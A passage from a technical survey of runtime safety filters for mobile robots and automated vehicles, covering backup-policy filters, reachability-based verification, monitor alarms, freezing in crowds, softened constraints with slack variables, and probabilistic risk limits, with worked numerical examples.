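*Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar induction for a filter that optimises the next command and the fallback together. At each step, the filter searches for a command close to the planner's that begins a predicted path into a known safe region. The basic model has no outside input, so a designer who wants to account for people has to add their worst-case movement.

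### Three ways to use a backup policy

A monitor can be much more cautious than the safety property requires, depending on which fallbacks it considers. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods that start from a backup policy, a rule for reaching a known safe region and staying there.

With a backup CBF, the type of function built earlier from a braking manoeuvre, the filter limits how fast the backup's safety margin may shrink, and the robot need not carry out the backup. Model predictive shielding checks whether the robot could follow the planner for one more control interval and then start the backup. If so, the planner stays in control. Otherwise, the backup takes over. The third method, gatekeeper, tries many switching times to find the longest period for which the robot can follow the planner and still have a working backup at the end.

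The difference matters when the backup is unavailable now but will be available soon. Suppose the delivery robot has to cross a strip 1 m wide in front of a fire exit, where it may not stop. It approaches at 1 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s², so it needs 0.5 m to stop. When it is 0.5 m from the strip, following the planner for another 0.1 seconds and then braking would leave it inside the strip. Model predictive shielding therefore stops it at the edge, and it never crosses. With gatekeeper, the monitor finds that the robot could continue for one second, brake, and stop just past the strip two seconds from now. If people move at up to 1.5 m/s and nobody is within 3 m of the robot's path (ignoring their body size), the crossing is safe.

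Kim and colleagues prove that whenever shielding does not override the planner, gatekeeper does not either, provided that its search includes the next control interval. The same holds for backup CBFs, except possibly at the edge of the region where the filter does not override the planner. They also ran two simulations, each with five random starting conditions. In the first, a robot had to travel down a narrow hallway with one side pocket to hide in, while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly passed through at twice the robot's top speed. In the second, a car's own lane was clear, but its backup manoeuvre was to change to a lane on the far side of a moving obstacle.

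| | Backup CBF | Model predictive shielding | gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervenes when | The command would erode the backup's margin too fast | The backup would fail after one more interval | No switching time in the search works |
| Hallway: time the planner is left alone | 28.8% | 55.3% | 87.5% |
| Hallway: robot reaches its goal | No | No | Yes |
| Highway: time the planner is left alone | 60.8% | 67.5% | 100% |
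| Mean computing time, hallway | 10.3 ms | 1.3 ms | 10.9 ms, or 1.3 ms in parallel |
| Mean computing time, highway | 27.9 ms | 2.6 ms | 3.6 ms, or 3.0 ms in parallel |

The robot in the hallway kept retreating to the pocket with the first two methods, but with gatekeeper it retreated once, let the obstacle pass and continued to the goal.

The advantage would be smaller among people. The search in the hallway covered up to 10 seconds of following the planner and 12 seconds of backup, and the obstacle repeated the same run each time. A person walking at up to 1.5 m/s could be anywhere within 33 m after 22 seconds, so few plans of that length would pass a worst-case check. Kim and colleagues also warn that gatekeeper behaves almost like shielding if its search is too short or too coarse, and that a poor backup policy or an inaccurate model limits all three methods.

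### Checking plans against all lawful traffic

Researchers ran the first large tests of this kind of monitor on road vehicles. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, checked whether the space a car might occupy could overlap with the reachable sets of other road users, and tried the method in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, extended the approach to arbitrary urban traffic. They promise "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as everybody else obeys the traffic rules.

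They tested it in simulations built from traffic recorded in Munich. It looked three to six seconds ahead, according to the Technical University of Munich's own account, *Security software for autonomous vehicles*. The scenarios included a left turn at a busy junction and a pedestrian who crossed illegally. The car carried out only safe trajectories, even when its planner ignored other traffic.

Pek and Althoff also put a monitor of this kind in a real BMW and ran 127 driving experiments, all without a collision. In one, they placed a foam car in the lane and used a malicious planner that picked random speeds and swerved from side to side. The BMW accelerated to about 10 m/s before the fallback stopped it directly in front of the foam car. In other experiments, the BMW swerved around a simulated car that cut in and braked, and around a foam pedestrian whose movement the computer simulated.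 Verification took less than 40 milliseconds.

To see how often the fallback would interfere in normal driving, they recorded a human driver on four trips through dense traffic and checked the driver's inputs afterwards. In the trip with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed (1.64%). At about four checks a second, those failures add up to less than half a minute of a roughly 23-minute trip. But the driver had the right of way on most of the route, and nobody carried out the fallbacks, so the result does not show how the traffic would have reacted to them.

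Outside experts expected more interference. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*, Benjamin Heydecker of University College London said that the 2020 method leads to low speeds and stop-go movement. John McDermid of the University of York pointed to a figure in which the car would be on a fallback path more than half the time. But Matthias Althoff told TUM that the module caused no loss of driving performance in the simulations. These statements can all be true of different situations, so a designer has to measure the intervention rate where the robot will work.

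### Monitors derived from a proof

A proof covers the controller in the model, but the robot runs other software on real hardware. Mitsch and colleagues close part of this gap with ModelPlex, a method that turns a KeYmaera X model into a formula that the robot can evaluate while it runs. The formula compares two successive sets of values and tests whether the verified model could have produced the change. For their passive-safety controller it requires, in outline, that

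‖v⁺‖ ≤ V, and the robot brakes, stays at rest or accelerates with enough clear distance.

Here v⁺ is the latest measured velocity of the obstacle, V is the assumed limit, and "enough" means the distance given in the passive-safety proof. The braking part also requires that the command is full braking and that the software has changed nothing else, such as the steering.

This formula combines two monitors whose failures mean different things. The second half checks the robot's own decision before the robot acts on it. If the planner commands acceleration with too little room, the monitor can replace the command with braking, and the proof still holds.

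The first half checks that other people move no faster than V. If someone does, the assumption is already false, and the monitor cannot undo that. The fallback may also fail, because its proof relied on the same V. Such an alarm means that the guarantee no longer holds. The same is true of a physical fault in the robot, such as brakes that deliver less than b on a wet floor, because a monitor can detect weak braking only after the robot has begun to brake.

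Mitsch and colleagues note that a fail-safe action must start early enough for the robot to stop in time, and that their monitors ensure this. The monitors can ensure it for the robot's decisions as long as the model's assumptions hold, but not for every possible violation of the speed limit.

### When somebody moves too fast

Return to the robot that travels at s = 1 m/s, brakes at b = 2 m/s² and assumes that nobody exceeds 2 m/s. A child starts to run straight at it at w = 4 m/s, and the tracking software needs τ = 0.3 seconds to establish that the child is over the limit. During that delay the gap shrinks by 1.5 m. The robot then takes half a second to stop, while it covers 0.25 m and the child covers 2 m. For the robot to be at rest when the child arrives, the gap at the start must be at least

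(s + w)τ + s²/2b + ws/b = 3.75 m.

The ordinary distance check lets the robot hold its speed with as little as 1.55 m clear. If the child starts from 1.6 m, the check makes the robot brake after 0.1 seconds, but the child hits it a quarter of a second later, while it is still moving at 0.54 m/s. The speed alarm goes off at 0.3 seconds and makes no difference, because the robot is already braking. If the child starts from 4 m, the alarm makes the robot brake 0.2 seconds sooner than the distance check would, and it stops in time. With the distance check alone, it would still be moving at 0.36 m/s on contact.

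An alarm is a poor substitute for a realistic speed assumption, though it can reduce the harm when the assumption fails. If the designer assumes a low speed and relies on the alarm for exceptions, the robot must keep 3.75 m clear for the alarm always to come in time. Assuming 4 m/s from the start reduces this to 2.75 m, because the robot does not have to wait for the tracker before allowing for a runner.

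After an alarm, the monitor can raise the limit for that person and check the fallback again. If the fallback passes, the robot has a new guarantee under that limit. If it fails, braking is probably still the best action, but the designer can no longer guarantee the result. Pek and Althoff say that their prediction software adjusts to individual road users who break the rules. Wells reports in *A next-gen safety algorithm may be the future of self-driving cars* that the 2020 method does not guarantee safety against deliberate attacks.

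Ron Chrisley of the University of Sussex, another expert the Science Media Centre quoted, objected that such a system might hit someone behaving illegally but predictably, when a different system would have allowed for that behaviour. He also asked how the car would know when to drop the assumption, since it probably could not tell children from adults. The objection is strong, because the robot may be too close by the time a child's speed reveals the mistake.

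A speed monitor also relies on the tracker to measure speed, so it may raise no alarm if the tracker misses the child or merges two people into one. McDermid pointed out more generally that if the planner and the monitor use the same sensors, one wrong measurement can cause errors in both. A separate sensor for the monitor, such as a simple laser scanner, makes this less likely but costs more.

### False alarms and needless braking

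A monitor that reacts faster usually raises more false alarms. Suppose the tracker calculates a person's speed from two position readings 0.1 seconds apart, each with an error of up to 5 cm. The calculated speed can be wrong by up to 1 m/s, so someone walking at 1.5 m/s may appear to exceed the 2 m/s limit. With readings half a second apart, the maximum error falls to 0.2 m/s and this false alarm disappears. But if the detection delay also grows to half a second, the gap needed to stop for the running child rises from 3.75 m to 4.75 m.

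Pek and Althoff examined all 101 failed checks from their worst trip by hand. In 47 of them the situation was unsafe or too uncertain, mostly because the human driver was too close to the car in front. The other 54 were false alarms. Of these, 33 occurred because the model did not include right-of-way rules, 14 because the optimisation software failed to find a fallback that existed, and 7 because a car ahead had driven off the map into a parking area, after which the software allowed for it going anywhere. The longest unnecessary fallback would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%.

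None of these errors would have made the monitor accept an unsafe plan, and the designer can fix most of them with a better map, more complete rules or a more reliable solver. They still matter because a robot that brakes for no visible reason can surprise the person behind it.

A gentler fallback also leads to more interventions. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains that comfortable braking takes longer, so the monitor has to predict further ahead and rejects more plans. A car travelling at 14 m/s stops in 3.5 seconds if it brakes at 4 m/s², the compromise used in that work. A pedestrian moving at 2 m/s can cover 7 m in that time. If the car brakes at 2 m/s², it takes 7 seconds to stop and the pedestrian can cover 14 m. Since the robot should rarely need its fallback, the designer can usually accept an uncomfortable one, unless it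 could throw a passenger or a load to the floor.

### Drivers who resist the filter

If the untrusted planner is a person, they may dislike the interventions and switch the system off. *Safety with Agency* gives the example of lane-keeping systems that prevent lane departures but bounce the car between the lane markings, so some drivers disable them.

The study tested two ways to intervene, with 83 people in a realistic racing simulator. One group of 29 drove with a last-resort filter, which left the driver alone until the car was about to leave its estimated safe set and then took over completely. Another 29 had a "human-centred" filter, which used a barrier condition to make the smallest correction it could. Both filters used the same neural estimate of safety, so they differed only in how they intervened. The remaining 25 had no filter. Everyone drove for ten minutes under their group's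 condition, with five minutes without help before and after. To control for a placebo effect, the researchers told all participants that they might receive AI assistance in the middle session.

The human-centred filter was active for 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter, but its average correction was smaller, at 0.184 on the study's scale compared with 0.305. Drivers with the human-centred filter felt significantly more in control than those with the last-resort filter and rated the drive as smoother. They did not differ significantly from drivers with no filter on either measure. They were more satisfied than both other groups.

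They also left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers. But the reduction in collisions was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in safety between the two filters. During training, the researchers treated the opposing car as part of the surroundings instead of as an adversary. An adversary could cause a crash at any time by swerving sideways, so a filter trained against one would never have let drivers race side by side. The filter therefore provides no worst-case guarantee against other cars.

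The study's results suggest that frequent small corrections work better for a human operator than a switch at the last possible moment. Pek and Althoff chose the late switch because designers usually want safety systems to intervene as late as possible. It leaves the planner the most freedom, and a sudden loss of control is not a problem when the planner is a program. Drivers may come to rely on frequent corrections, though, which the researchers list as a risk of longer use. The participants also felt no physical motion, so their ratings of smoothness may not carry over to a real car.

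### Monitors around learned planners

Learned planners make runtime assurance more attractive because developers retrain them often and can seldom verify them. By 2024, designers were building planners that pair each plan with a fallback. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), every behaviour module must supply a fail-safe trajectory with its plan, and a verifier checks that trajectory against the worst-case movements of other agents. If the check fails, the system can use further layers of fallback.

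*SanDRA* (2025) uses reachable sets and fail-safe manoeuvres to constrain a large language model that makes driving decisions. It models interaction with other vehicles using their likely trajectories, but relies on the reachable sets for safety. The guarantee holds even if the language model proposes a bad manoeuvre, but it depends on the assumed traffic rules and the accuracy of the vehicle models.

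Other recent checkers provide weaker assurance. *VisioPath* (2025), a planner guided by a vision-language model, checks each trajectory by predicting that every other vehicle will keep its current velocity. The paper describes this as a quick safety assessment, not a formal guarantee, since the prediction fails once a car brakes or turns. *DriveVer* (2026) uses a learned model to evaluate and correct the trajectories of other learned planners. It raised the benchmark score of one planner, DiffusionDrive, by 0.9 points, and in one case corrected a path that would have hit a bus. The higher average score is useful, but it does not show that DriveVer catches every dangerous plan.

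If a learned planner is described as having a "safety layer", an assessor should ask which movements by other people the layer checks plans against, and whether the robot already has a verified fallback when the layer rejects a plan. If the robot only starts looking for a fallback then, the inductive safety argument fails, and a safe fallback may no longer exist.

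## Softening the constraint when no action satisfies it

A robot whose fallback has become invalid still needs a command in every control cycle, but a hard constraint can leave it without one. The quadratic program in a safety filter may have no solution, in which case the solver reports "infeasible" and returns no motor command. Morton, Arrizabalaga and colleagues (2026) point out in *ElastiQP* that every added constraint is another chance of a momentary conflict, and that complex robots can have hundreds of them. Even when a solution exists, the robot may stay safe but make no progress, because the planner keeps choosing to stand still if every path forward might lead to a collision.

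### The freezing robot problem

Trautman (2013) analyses this second failure, known as the freezing robot problem, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*. In complex enough surroundings, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours even though a usable path typically exists. Trautman showed that even perfect prediction of each person would not solve the problem. Many researchers had blamed prediction uncertainty, which soon spreads over the whole floor, like the reachable sets described earlier.

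Suppose the planner knows the exact path that each of n people will take, and treats those paths as fixed. It scores each robot path by adding penalties for collisions to the path's length, and the best path has the lowest score. Each extra person takes up more of the same floor area, so even the lowest score grows without limit as n increases. Uncertainty makes this worse because each person's possible positions cover more of the floor.

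For example, four people walk side by side down a corridor 3 m wide. Each is 50 cm wide and they are evenly spaced, which leaves five gaps of 20 cm. A robot 60 cm wide fits through none of them. But when the people see the robot coming, they can close up and leave it a single gap of 1 m. The planner can find this gap only if it predicts how people will respond to the robot's movement, not just what they would do without the robot.

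Trautman's remedy is to model the robot and the people together. The method, called interacting Gaussian processes, starts with a separate probability distribution over each agent's whole path. It then multiplies these by a factor that makes a combination of paths less likely the closer two of them come. For two agents a distance d apart at some moment, the factor is

1 − c·exp(−d²/2ℓ²),

where c sets the strength of the avoidance and ℓ its range. The robot follows its own part of the most likely combination. If someone refuses to give way, the new observations gradually outweigh the expectation that they will, and the robot goes round them.

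Trautman tested the method in a 488-run study in a Caltech dining hall. At densities near one person per square metre, a version that also modelled people's possible destinations performed about as well as humans steering the robot remotely. A planner without the cooperation model behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

This is good evidence for modelling cooperation, but the method provides no hard constraint. When c is below 1, even paths that collide still have some probability, and a person looking at a phone may not cooperate. A designer can put a passive-safety filter beneath the cooperative planner, but the filter will then limit the robot's speed. In a randomly scattered crowd of one person per square metre, the nearest person is on average half a metre away. At that distance, the filter would allow the delivery robot in the passive-safety example to move at no more than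 0.16 m/s.

### Other ways to unfreeze a robot

A robot can misjudge people even in a crowd far too sparse to stop it. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024) describes a robot and a person meeting at a door wide enough for both. If the robot predicts the person's path before planning its own, it expects no room and dodges needlessly. If it plans both paths together but judges the person's flexibility from their behaviour in open space, it expects them to rush through the gap and rushes too. Sun and colleagues propose a model in which that flexibility changes during the encounter, but they demonstrate it only on this case.

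Other methods try to prevent the robot from freezing or to clear a path for it. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where people crossing the robot's path will be, draws a zone around those positions, and turns the robot just far enough to miss the zone. The paper reports over 80% less freezing than earlier methods. In *HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the robot follows a group of people moving in its direction. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) uses reinforcement learning to train a planner, which learns by trial and error to coordinate with people.

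In *L2B*, Nishimura and Yonetani (2020) let a simulated robot beep to ask people to move. With 15 people around it, beeping cut the share of runs that timed out from 15.8% to 0.2% but raised the share that ended in a collision from 6.4% to 11.8%. With 20 people, both rates fell. Beeping reduced freezing in these simulations, but its effect on safety depended on the crowd.

A planner that rarely freezes can still hit people, as a simulation by Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* shows. They placed a robot in a 3 m square with up to 21 people. Their learned policy spent less than 1% of its time frozen. In the densest runs, it reached its goal without a collision 86.4% of the time, compared with 74.8% for ORCA, a geometric method that assumes each agent does half the avoiding. But the policy reached its goal in more than 98% of runs, so in at least 11% of the densest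 runs it hit someone on the way.

Results of this kind also depend on how the simulated people behave. In the simulator used for *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026), people avoid one another but ignore the robot, so a policy cannot score well by relying on them to move out of the robot's way. An assessor should check whether the simulated people behind a success rate avoid the robot.

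### Slack variables and exact penalties

When the optimiser itself has no solution, engineers usually add a slack variable s to a constraint. The controller may then break the constraint by s, at a price. In the lobby example, the filter let the robot move towards a person at no more than 0.5 m/s. Suppose the planner asks for 2 m/s straight towards them. The softened filter solves

minimise (u − 2)² + ws, subject to u ≤ 0.5 + s and s ≥ 0.

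At u = 0.5, going faster reduces the first term at a rate of 3 per m/s and adds a penalty at a rate of w. If w is above 3, the penalty grows faster than the first term shrinks, so the filter returns exactly 0.5 m/s, as the hard version would. If w is 2, the filter returns 1 m/s and violates the constraint, even though 0.5 m/s would satisfy it.

A penalty is called exact if it reproduces the hard solution whenever one exists. The threshold, here 3, is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the cost would fall if the designer loosened the limit. The multiplier changes with the situation. It rises to 7 if the planner commands 4 m/s, so a weight that passed every test at low commanded speeds may fail at higher ones. The designer needs a weight above the largest multiplier that can occur. In this example, any weight above 10 is enough if the command and the limit both lie between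 −2.5 and 2.5 m/s. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* warns that an enormous weight can itself do harm, so it isn't a safe default.

Many designers penalise s² instead. That penalty is close to zero for small violations, so the filter always allows a small one, as the table shows for the 2 m/s command.

| Weight w | Speed with penalty ws | Speed with penalty ws² |
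|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 4 | 0.50 m/s | 0.80 m/s |
| 10 | 0.50 m/s | 0.64 m/s |
| 100 | 0.50 m/s | 0.51 m/s |

### Which constraint gives way

The choice of penalty matters even more when the constraints conflict. Morton and colleagues prefer a linear penalty because it relaxes only the conflicting constraints, whereas a squared penalty also causes small violations of the others. They illustrate the choice of weights with a robot backed into a corner while an obstacle moves towards it. The robot leaves the workspace if the designer penalises collision more heavily than crossing the boundary, and otherwise stays inside and is hit. For a delivery robot, leaving is right when the obstacle is a person and the boundary is a painted line, but not when the boundary is the top of a staircase.

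With a linear penalty, the parcel's destination can determine which of two people the robot puts at risk. In the corridor example, where the robot has half a metre of margin on each side, the barrier condition for person 1 requires it to move away from them at 0.3 m/s or more, and the condition for person 2 requires the same in the opposite direction. At any velocity between those two, the slacks add up to 0.6 m/s, so with equal weights the total penalty is constant and the choice depends on the velocity the planner requests. If the planner requests 1 m/s towards person 2, the filter satisfies person 1's constraint in full and drives towards person 2 at 0.3 m/s. Penalising only the larger slack, with a weight above 2, makes the robot stop instead, which at least preserves passive safety.

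Some constraints should stay hard. Morton and colleagues keep the equations of motion hard, since a command that contradicts them is meaningless. The filters in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* also keep the actuator limits hard. If safety conflicts with progress, the designer can soften only the progress constraint. Zinage and Bakolas discuss a program with one slack variable for reaching the goal and another for the barrier condition. Safety requires only the barrier slack to be zero.

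### Ranked rules

Weighted penalties can also add up in ways the designer did not intend. Suppose the penalty is 100 points per m/s for hitting a person, 10 points per m/s for hitting furniture, and 1 point per second of delay. When someone steps out of a doorway, the robot can brake, touch them at 0.1 m/s and lose two seconds, for a total of 12 points, or swerve into a cupboard at 0.8 m/s and lose five seconds, for 13. The robot touches the person only because swerving would take three seconds longer.

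Ranking the rules ensures that delay never outweighs a contact. The controller first finds the smallest possible violation of the most important rule. Among the actions that achieve it, the controller then finds the smallest violation of the next rule, and so on. Minimum-violation planning compares whole paths in the same way, so the robot breaks the least important rules first and only as much as it must.

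For a robot with many joints, hierarchical quadratic programming solves one quadratic program per priority level, without undoing the results of higher levels. *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming* (2026) applies this method to robots in physical contact with people. It distinguishes strict tasks from soft ones and suggests soft limits for quantities such as kinetic energy and power, whose exact upper limits are hard to define.

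However, a strict ranking doesn't account for the size of each violation, so the robot would drive through a glass door to avoid brushing somebody's sleeve at 1 cm/s. The designer can fix this with a tolerance that permits contact below some harmless speed, but then has to justify that speed too.

### Limits on expected cost

For learned policies, the usual soft formulation is a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the available actions, the probabilities of what happens next, and a reward r at each step. The constrained version adds a separate cost c, and looks for the policy that will

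maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(t)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(t)] ≤ D.

E is the average over all possible outcomes, D is the limit, and γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that gives later steps less weight. A common training method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, raising λ while the average cost exceeds D and lowering it when the average cost is below D. The designer therefore chooses D, which has a physical meaning, and training finds λ.

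But the limit applies only to the average. Let the cost be the kinetic energy of the robot when it hits someone, without discounting, and let D be 0.01 joules per delivery. A 50 kg robot that nudges somebody at 2 cm/s on every delivery meets this limit exactly. So does one that makes 9,999 deliveries without a contact and on the next hits somebody at 2 m/s, with an energy of 100 joules. The two robots have the same expected cost, but only the second is likely to put anyone in hospital. (A chance constraint, which limits the probability of a violation, would count contacts but ignore how hard they are.)

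Discounting can hide even more, because with γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second, a collision one minute into a delivery counts for only 0.24% of its undiscounted weight. Setting D = 0 would rule out all violations except those with zero probability, but no finite number of training runs can confirm that an average is exactly zero.

The same caution applies to vision-language-action policies, neural networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into motor commands. Developers can train such a policy under a limit on safety violations, but the limit then applies to an average over the training scenes. The network also produces a command for every image, even when no safe command exists, so detecting those cases requires a separate filter after the network.

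### The 2021 comparison of hard and soft constraints

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues, 2021) compares three versions of a learning method in a simple two-dimensional simulation, where three agents had to reach their targets without colliding. The first version didn't correct the agents' actions. The second used a central safety layer that changed all three agents' actions as little as possible to satisfy hard constraints. The third added slack to those constraints with a linear penalty, a method from *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000). Because the exact threshold for the penalty weight takes long to compute, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues chose a large weight, 1,000.

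In normal conditions, neither constrained version had any collisions. The researchers then made the task harder by either starting agents in unsafe positions or adding a random disturbance after every step. They trained each version ten times for 8,000 episodes. The table gives the average totals.

| | Unconstrained | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training collisions, unsafe starts | 174,267 | 27,210 | 3,977 |
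| Training collisions, disturbances | 194,844 | 112,190 | 3,899 |
| Test collisions, unsafe starts | 1,387 | 137 | 53 |
| Test collisions, disturbances | 1,500 | 678 | 41 |
| Training reward, unsafe starts | −94 | −84 | −136 |
| Training reward, disturbances | −92 | −90 | −87 |

With disturbances, the hard version reduced training collisions by 42% and the soft version by 98%. The hard version's optimization problem became infeasible in 56.7% of those episodes and in 20.9% of the episodes with unsafe starts. When it did, the safety layer could not correct the agents' actions, so the agents executed them unchanged. The soft layer always returned the best correction it could find, but with it the agents earned clearly less reward after unsafe starts.

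The experiment shows that a filter must not pass the planner's raw command through when it finds no solution. The hard version had no fallback, so the experiment does not show that soft constraints are safer than hard ones in general. A hard filter that braked whenever it found no solution might have done much better. All three agents also obeyed the same safety layer, so the result is weak evidence about safety around people, who obey none.

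### Softened filters on recent robots

By 2026, slack had become a routine part of safety filters. Morton and colleagues note that such filters already run on drones, robot arms and humanoids. A robot may need a new command every millisecond, but a separate slack variable for each of several hundred constraints slows an ordinary solver down. Morton and colleagues' solver eliminates these variables algebraically and returns a usable command for infeasible problems up to 40 times faster than the best alternative.

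*Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) uses slack in controlling uncrewed boats. The boats' programs can become infeasible if the boats start too close together, or if wind and currents that the model omits push them towards each other. The method adds slack only to the constraints that make a program infeasible and penalises it heavily, so if a boat drifts too close to another, its controller acts strongly to move it away.

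Other designers try to make slack unnecessary. *V-OCBF* (2025) learns a barrier function that accounts for the actuator limits, and its slack stayed close to zero throughout the experiments. This suggests that the function suits the robot, but the evidence covers only the situations tested.

### Logging and limiting the slack

With slack, a robot always has a command, and when no action satisfies the constraint, that command can still reduce the harm. In *Optimization Based Collision Avoidance for Multi-Agent Dynamical Systems in Goal Reaching Task* (Patnaik and Hota, 2021), the slack measures how deeply the robot would overlap an obstacle, so if a collision is unavoidable, the planner looks for the path with the least overlap. But a softened program reports success in every cycle, so unless someone checks the slack, a robot that regularly breaks its safety constraint looks the same in the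 logs as one that never does.

For every cycle with positive slack, the designer should therefore record which constraint was relaxed and by how much, together with the state, the planner's command and the actual value of h. Positive slack in a barrier condition means that h is falling faster than the filter normally allows. It does not by itself mean contact, because h may still be well above zero.

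The log should also record whether the violation was necessary. As *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* notes, slack can be positive even when a permitted action satisfies the constraint. A second program can check for this by ignoring the planner's command and minimising only the slack, within the actuator limits. If the minimum is zero, the controller violated the constraint to make more progress, and the penalty needs correcting. If it is positive, no permitted action satisfied the constraint. In the lobby example with w = 2, the filter uses a slack of 0.5 m/s, but the second program finds a minimum of zero.

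Slack can also trigger a response while the robot is moving. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) feeds the slack and the remaining safety margin to a supervisor that adjusts the balance between performance and safety. A simple version for the delivery robot would lower its top speed after the first unexplained slack and call an operator if it happened again.

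The strongest measure is a hard cap. If the slack in the barrier condition never exceeds σ, then

ḣ ≥ −αh − σ,

and a robot that starts with h ≥ 0 can never let h fall below −σ/α. As with the runner who exceeded the assumed speed limit, the robot loses only part of its margin if σ/α is small enough, so "never touch" is still a hard constraint. The cap brings back the possibility that the program has no solution, and the designer must then have the robot brake, not pass on the planner's command.

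## Bounding the probability of a violation

A cap on slack limits how far a robot may break its constraint. A chance constraint limits how likely the robot is to break it at all. If α is the risk that the designer accepts, it reads

P(h(x(t)) ≥ 0 for every t from 0 to T) ≥ 1 − α.

A designer uses a chance constraint when every believable limit on people's behaviour is so loose that a robot planning for the worst case could hardly move. The probability has to come from either a model of how people move or recordings of them, and most of the problems that can arise with a chance constraint start with that model or those recordings.

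### Per step, per trip and per lifetime

A 5% risk is hard to interpret unless the designer states what period it covers. If the delivery robot has a 5% chance of a violation on each trip and the trips are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 100 trips is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. Dependence between trips can change that probability, but the expected number of trips with a violation is still five in 100.

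Suppose the robot makes 20 trips a day, 250 days a year, for five years. To keep the risk of any violation over those 25,000 trips to 5%, the designer must keep the risk per trip to about two in a million. If a trip lasts two minutes and the planner works in steps of 0.1 seconds, the limit per step is about 1.7 in a billion. An assessor who reads "99.9% safe" should therefore ask which period the figure covers.

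Many planners limit the risk at each step separately because that is easier to compute. De Groot, Ferranti and colleagues (2023) explain in *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* that these planners can then bound the total risk with Boole's inequality, which states that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances. The sum is a valid bound, but it can be far too high. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a person is standing where the robot will spend ten steps. The sum is 10%, although the real risk is 1%, because the same person accounts for all ten steps. Halving the time step doubles the sum to 20%. De Groot and colleagues warn that such overestimates can make the robot freeze. *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling* (2020) reduces the overestimate by adding up only the probability of entering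 a collision during each interval.

De Groot and colleagues instead limit the risk of the whole plan. Their planner draws samples from the predicted motion, each containing a path for every person, and looks for one robot path that avoids every person in every sample. Using more samples lowers the risk, and the designer fixes the number in advance. The method works with any shape of distribution and runs in tens of milliseconds. But if the distribution comes from a prediction model, the guarantee covers only motion that follows the model's distribution, and real people may move differently.

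### The best achievable probability

A designer may also want to know how low the risk could go with the best possible controller. Schmid and Lygeros (2022), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming*, describe this as finding the highest achievable probability that the state stays in a safe region for a given period. The calculation, known as stochastic reachability, works backwards in time like the differential game, but averages over what people do instead of assuming the worst:

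V(x, k) = max over u of E[V(f(x, u, d), k+1)] if h(x) ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

At the last step, V is 1 in every state that satisfies the constraint. Suppose crossing a junction now carries a 2% risk, waiting one step carries a 0.1% risk, and crossing after the wait carries a 0.5% risk. Crossing now gives V = 0.98 and waiting gives V = 0.999 × 0.995 ≈ 0.994, so the robot waits.

*A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) defines the safety probability over a fixed number of steps, whereas a worst-case safe set has no time limit. Without a limit, the probability of staying safe would be zero if every hour carried at least some fixed risk. As in the game, exact solutions become impractical with more than a few state variables, and *Stochastic reachability of a target tube* (2018) lists the approximations that researchers use instead.

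*Safe multi-agent motion planning under uncertainty for drones using filtered reinforcement learning* (Safaoui, Vinod and colleagues, 2023) is an early paper that combines these ideas with a learned planner. They trained a neural network to fly a single drone past fixed obstacles, then used a safety filter to correct the plans of several drones at once. The filter limited the probability of each kind of collision at each step. It also used reachability to choose final states for the plans, so that a solution would still exist at the next step. If the designer specifies a risk for the whole plan, the method can divide it equally among the steps. They tested the filter on real quadrotors, but one central computer commanded every drone, so there were no uncontrolled agents.

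Their method also assumes that errors follow a normal distribution of known size. A planner can then meet a chance constraint by keeping extra distance from obstacles. If the error along the line to an obstacle has a standard deviation of 10 cm, a 5% risk requires 16 cm of extra distance and a one-in-a-million risk only 48 cm. The distance grows so little because large errors are very rare under a normal distribution. They are probably much more common when people suddenly run or turn round.

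### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It uses past prediction errors to draw a region that contains the next outcome with a chosen probability. For the delivery robot it works like this:

1. Take any trajectory predictor, which forecasts a person's position ŷ(t) at each moment of a trip.
2. Record N calibration runs that played no part in training the predictor.
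3. Give each run an error score, the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any time in the run.
4. Sort the scores and take the one with rank ⌈(N+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the radius r.
5. Plan a path that always stays at least r further from the predicted position than the contact distance.

With N = 99 and α = 0.05, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the radius is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 0.8 m and the robot and a person touch when their centres are 0.6 m apart, the robot must keep its centre 1.4 m from each predicted position.

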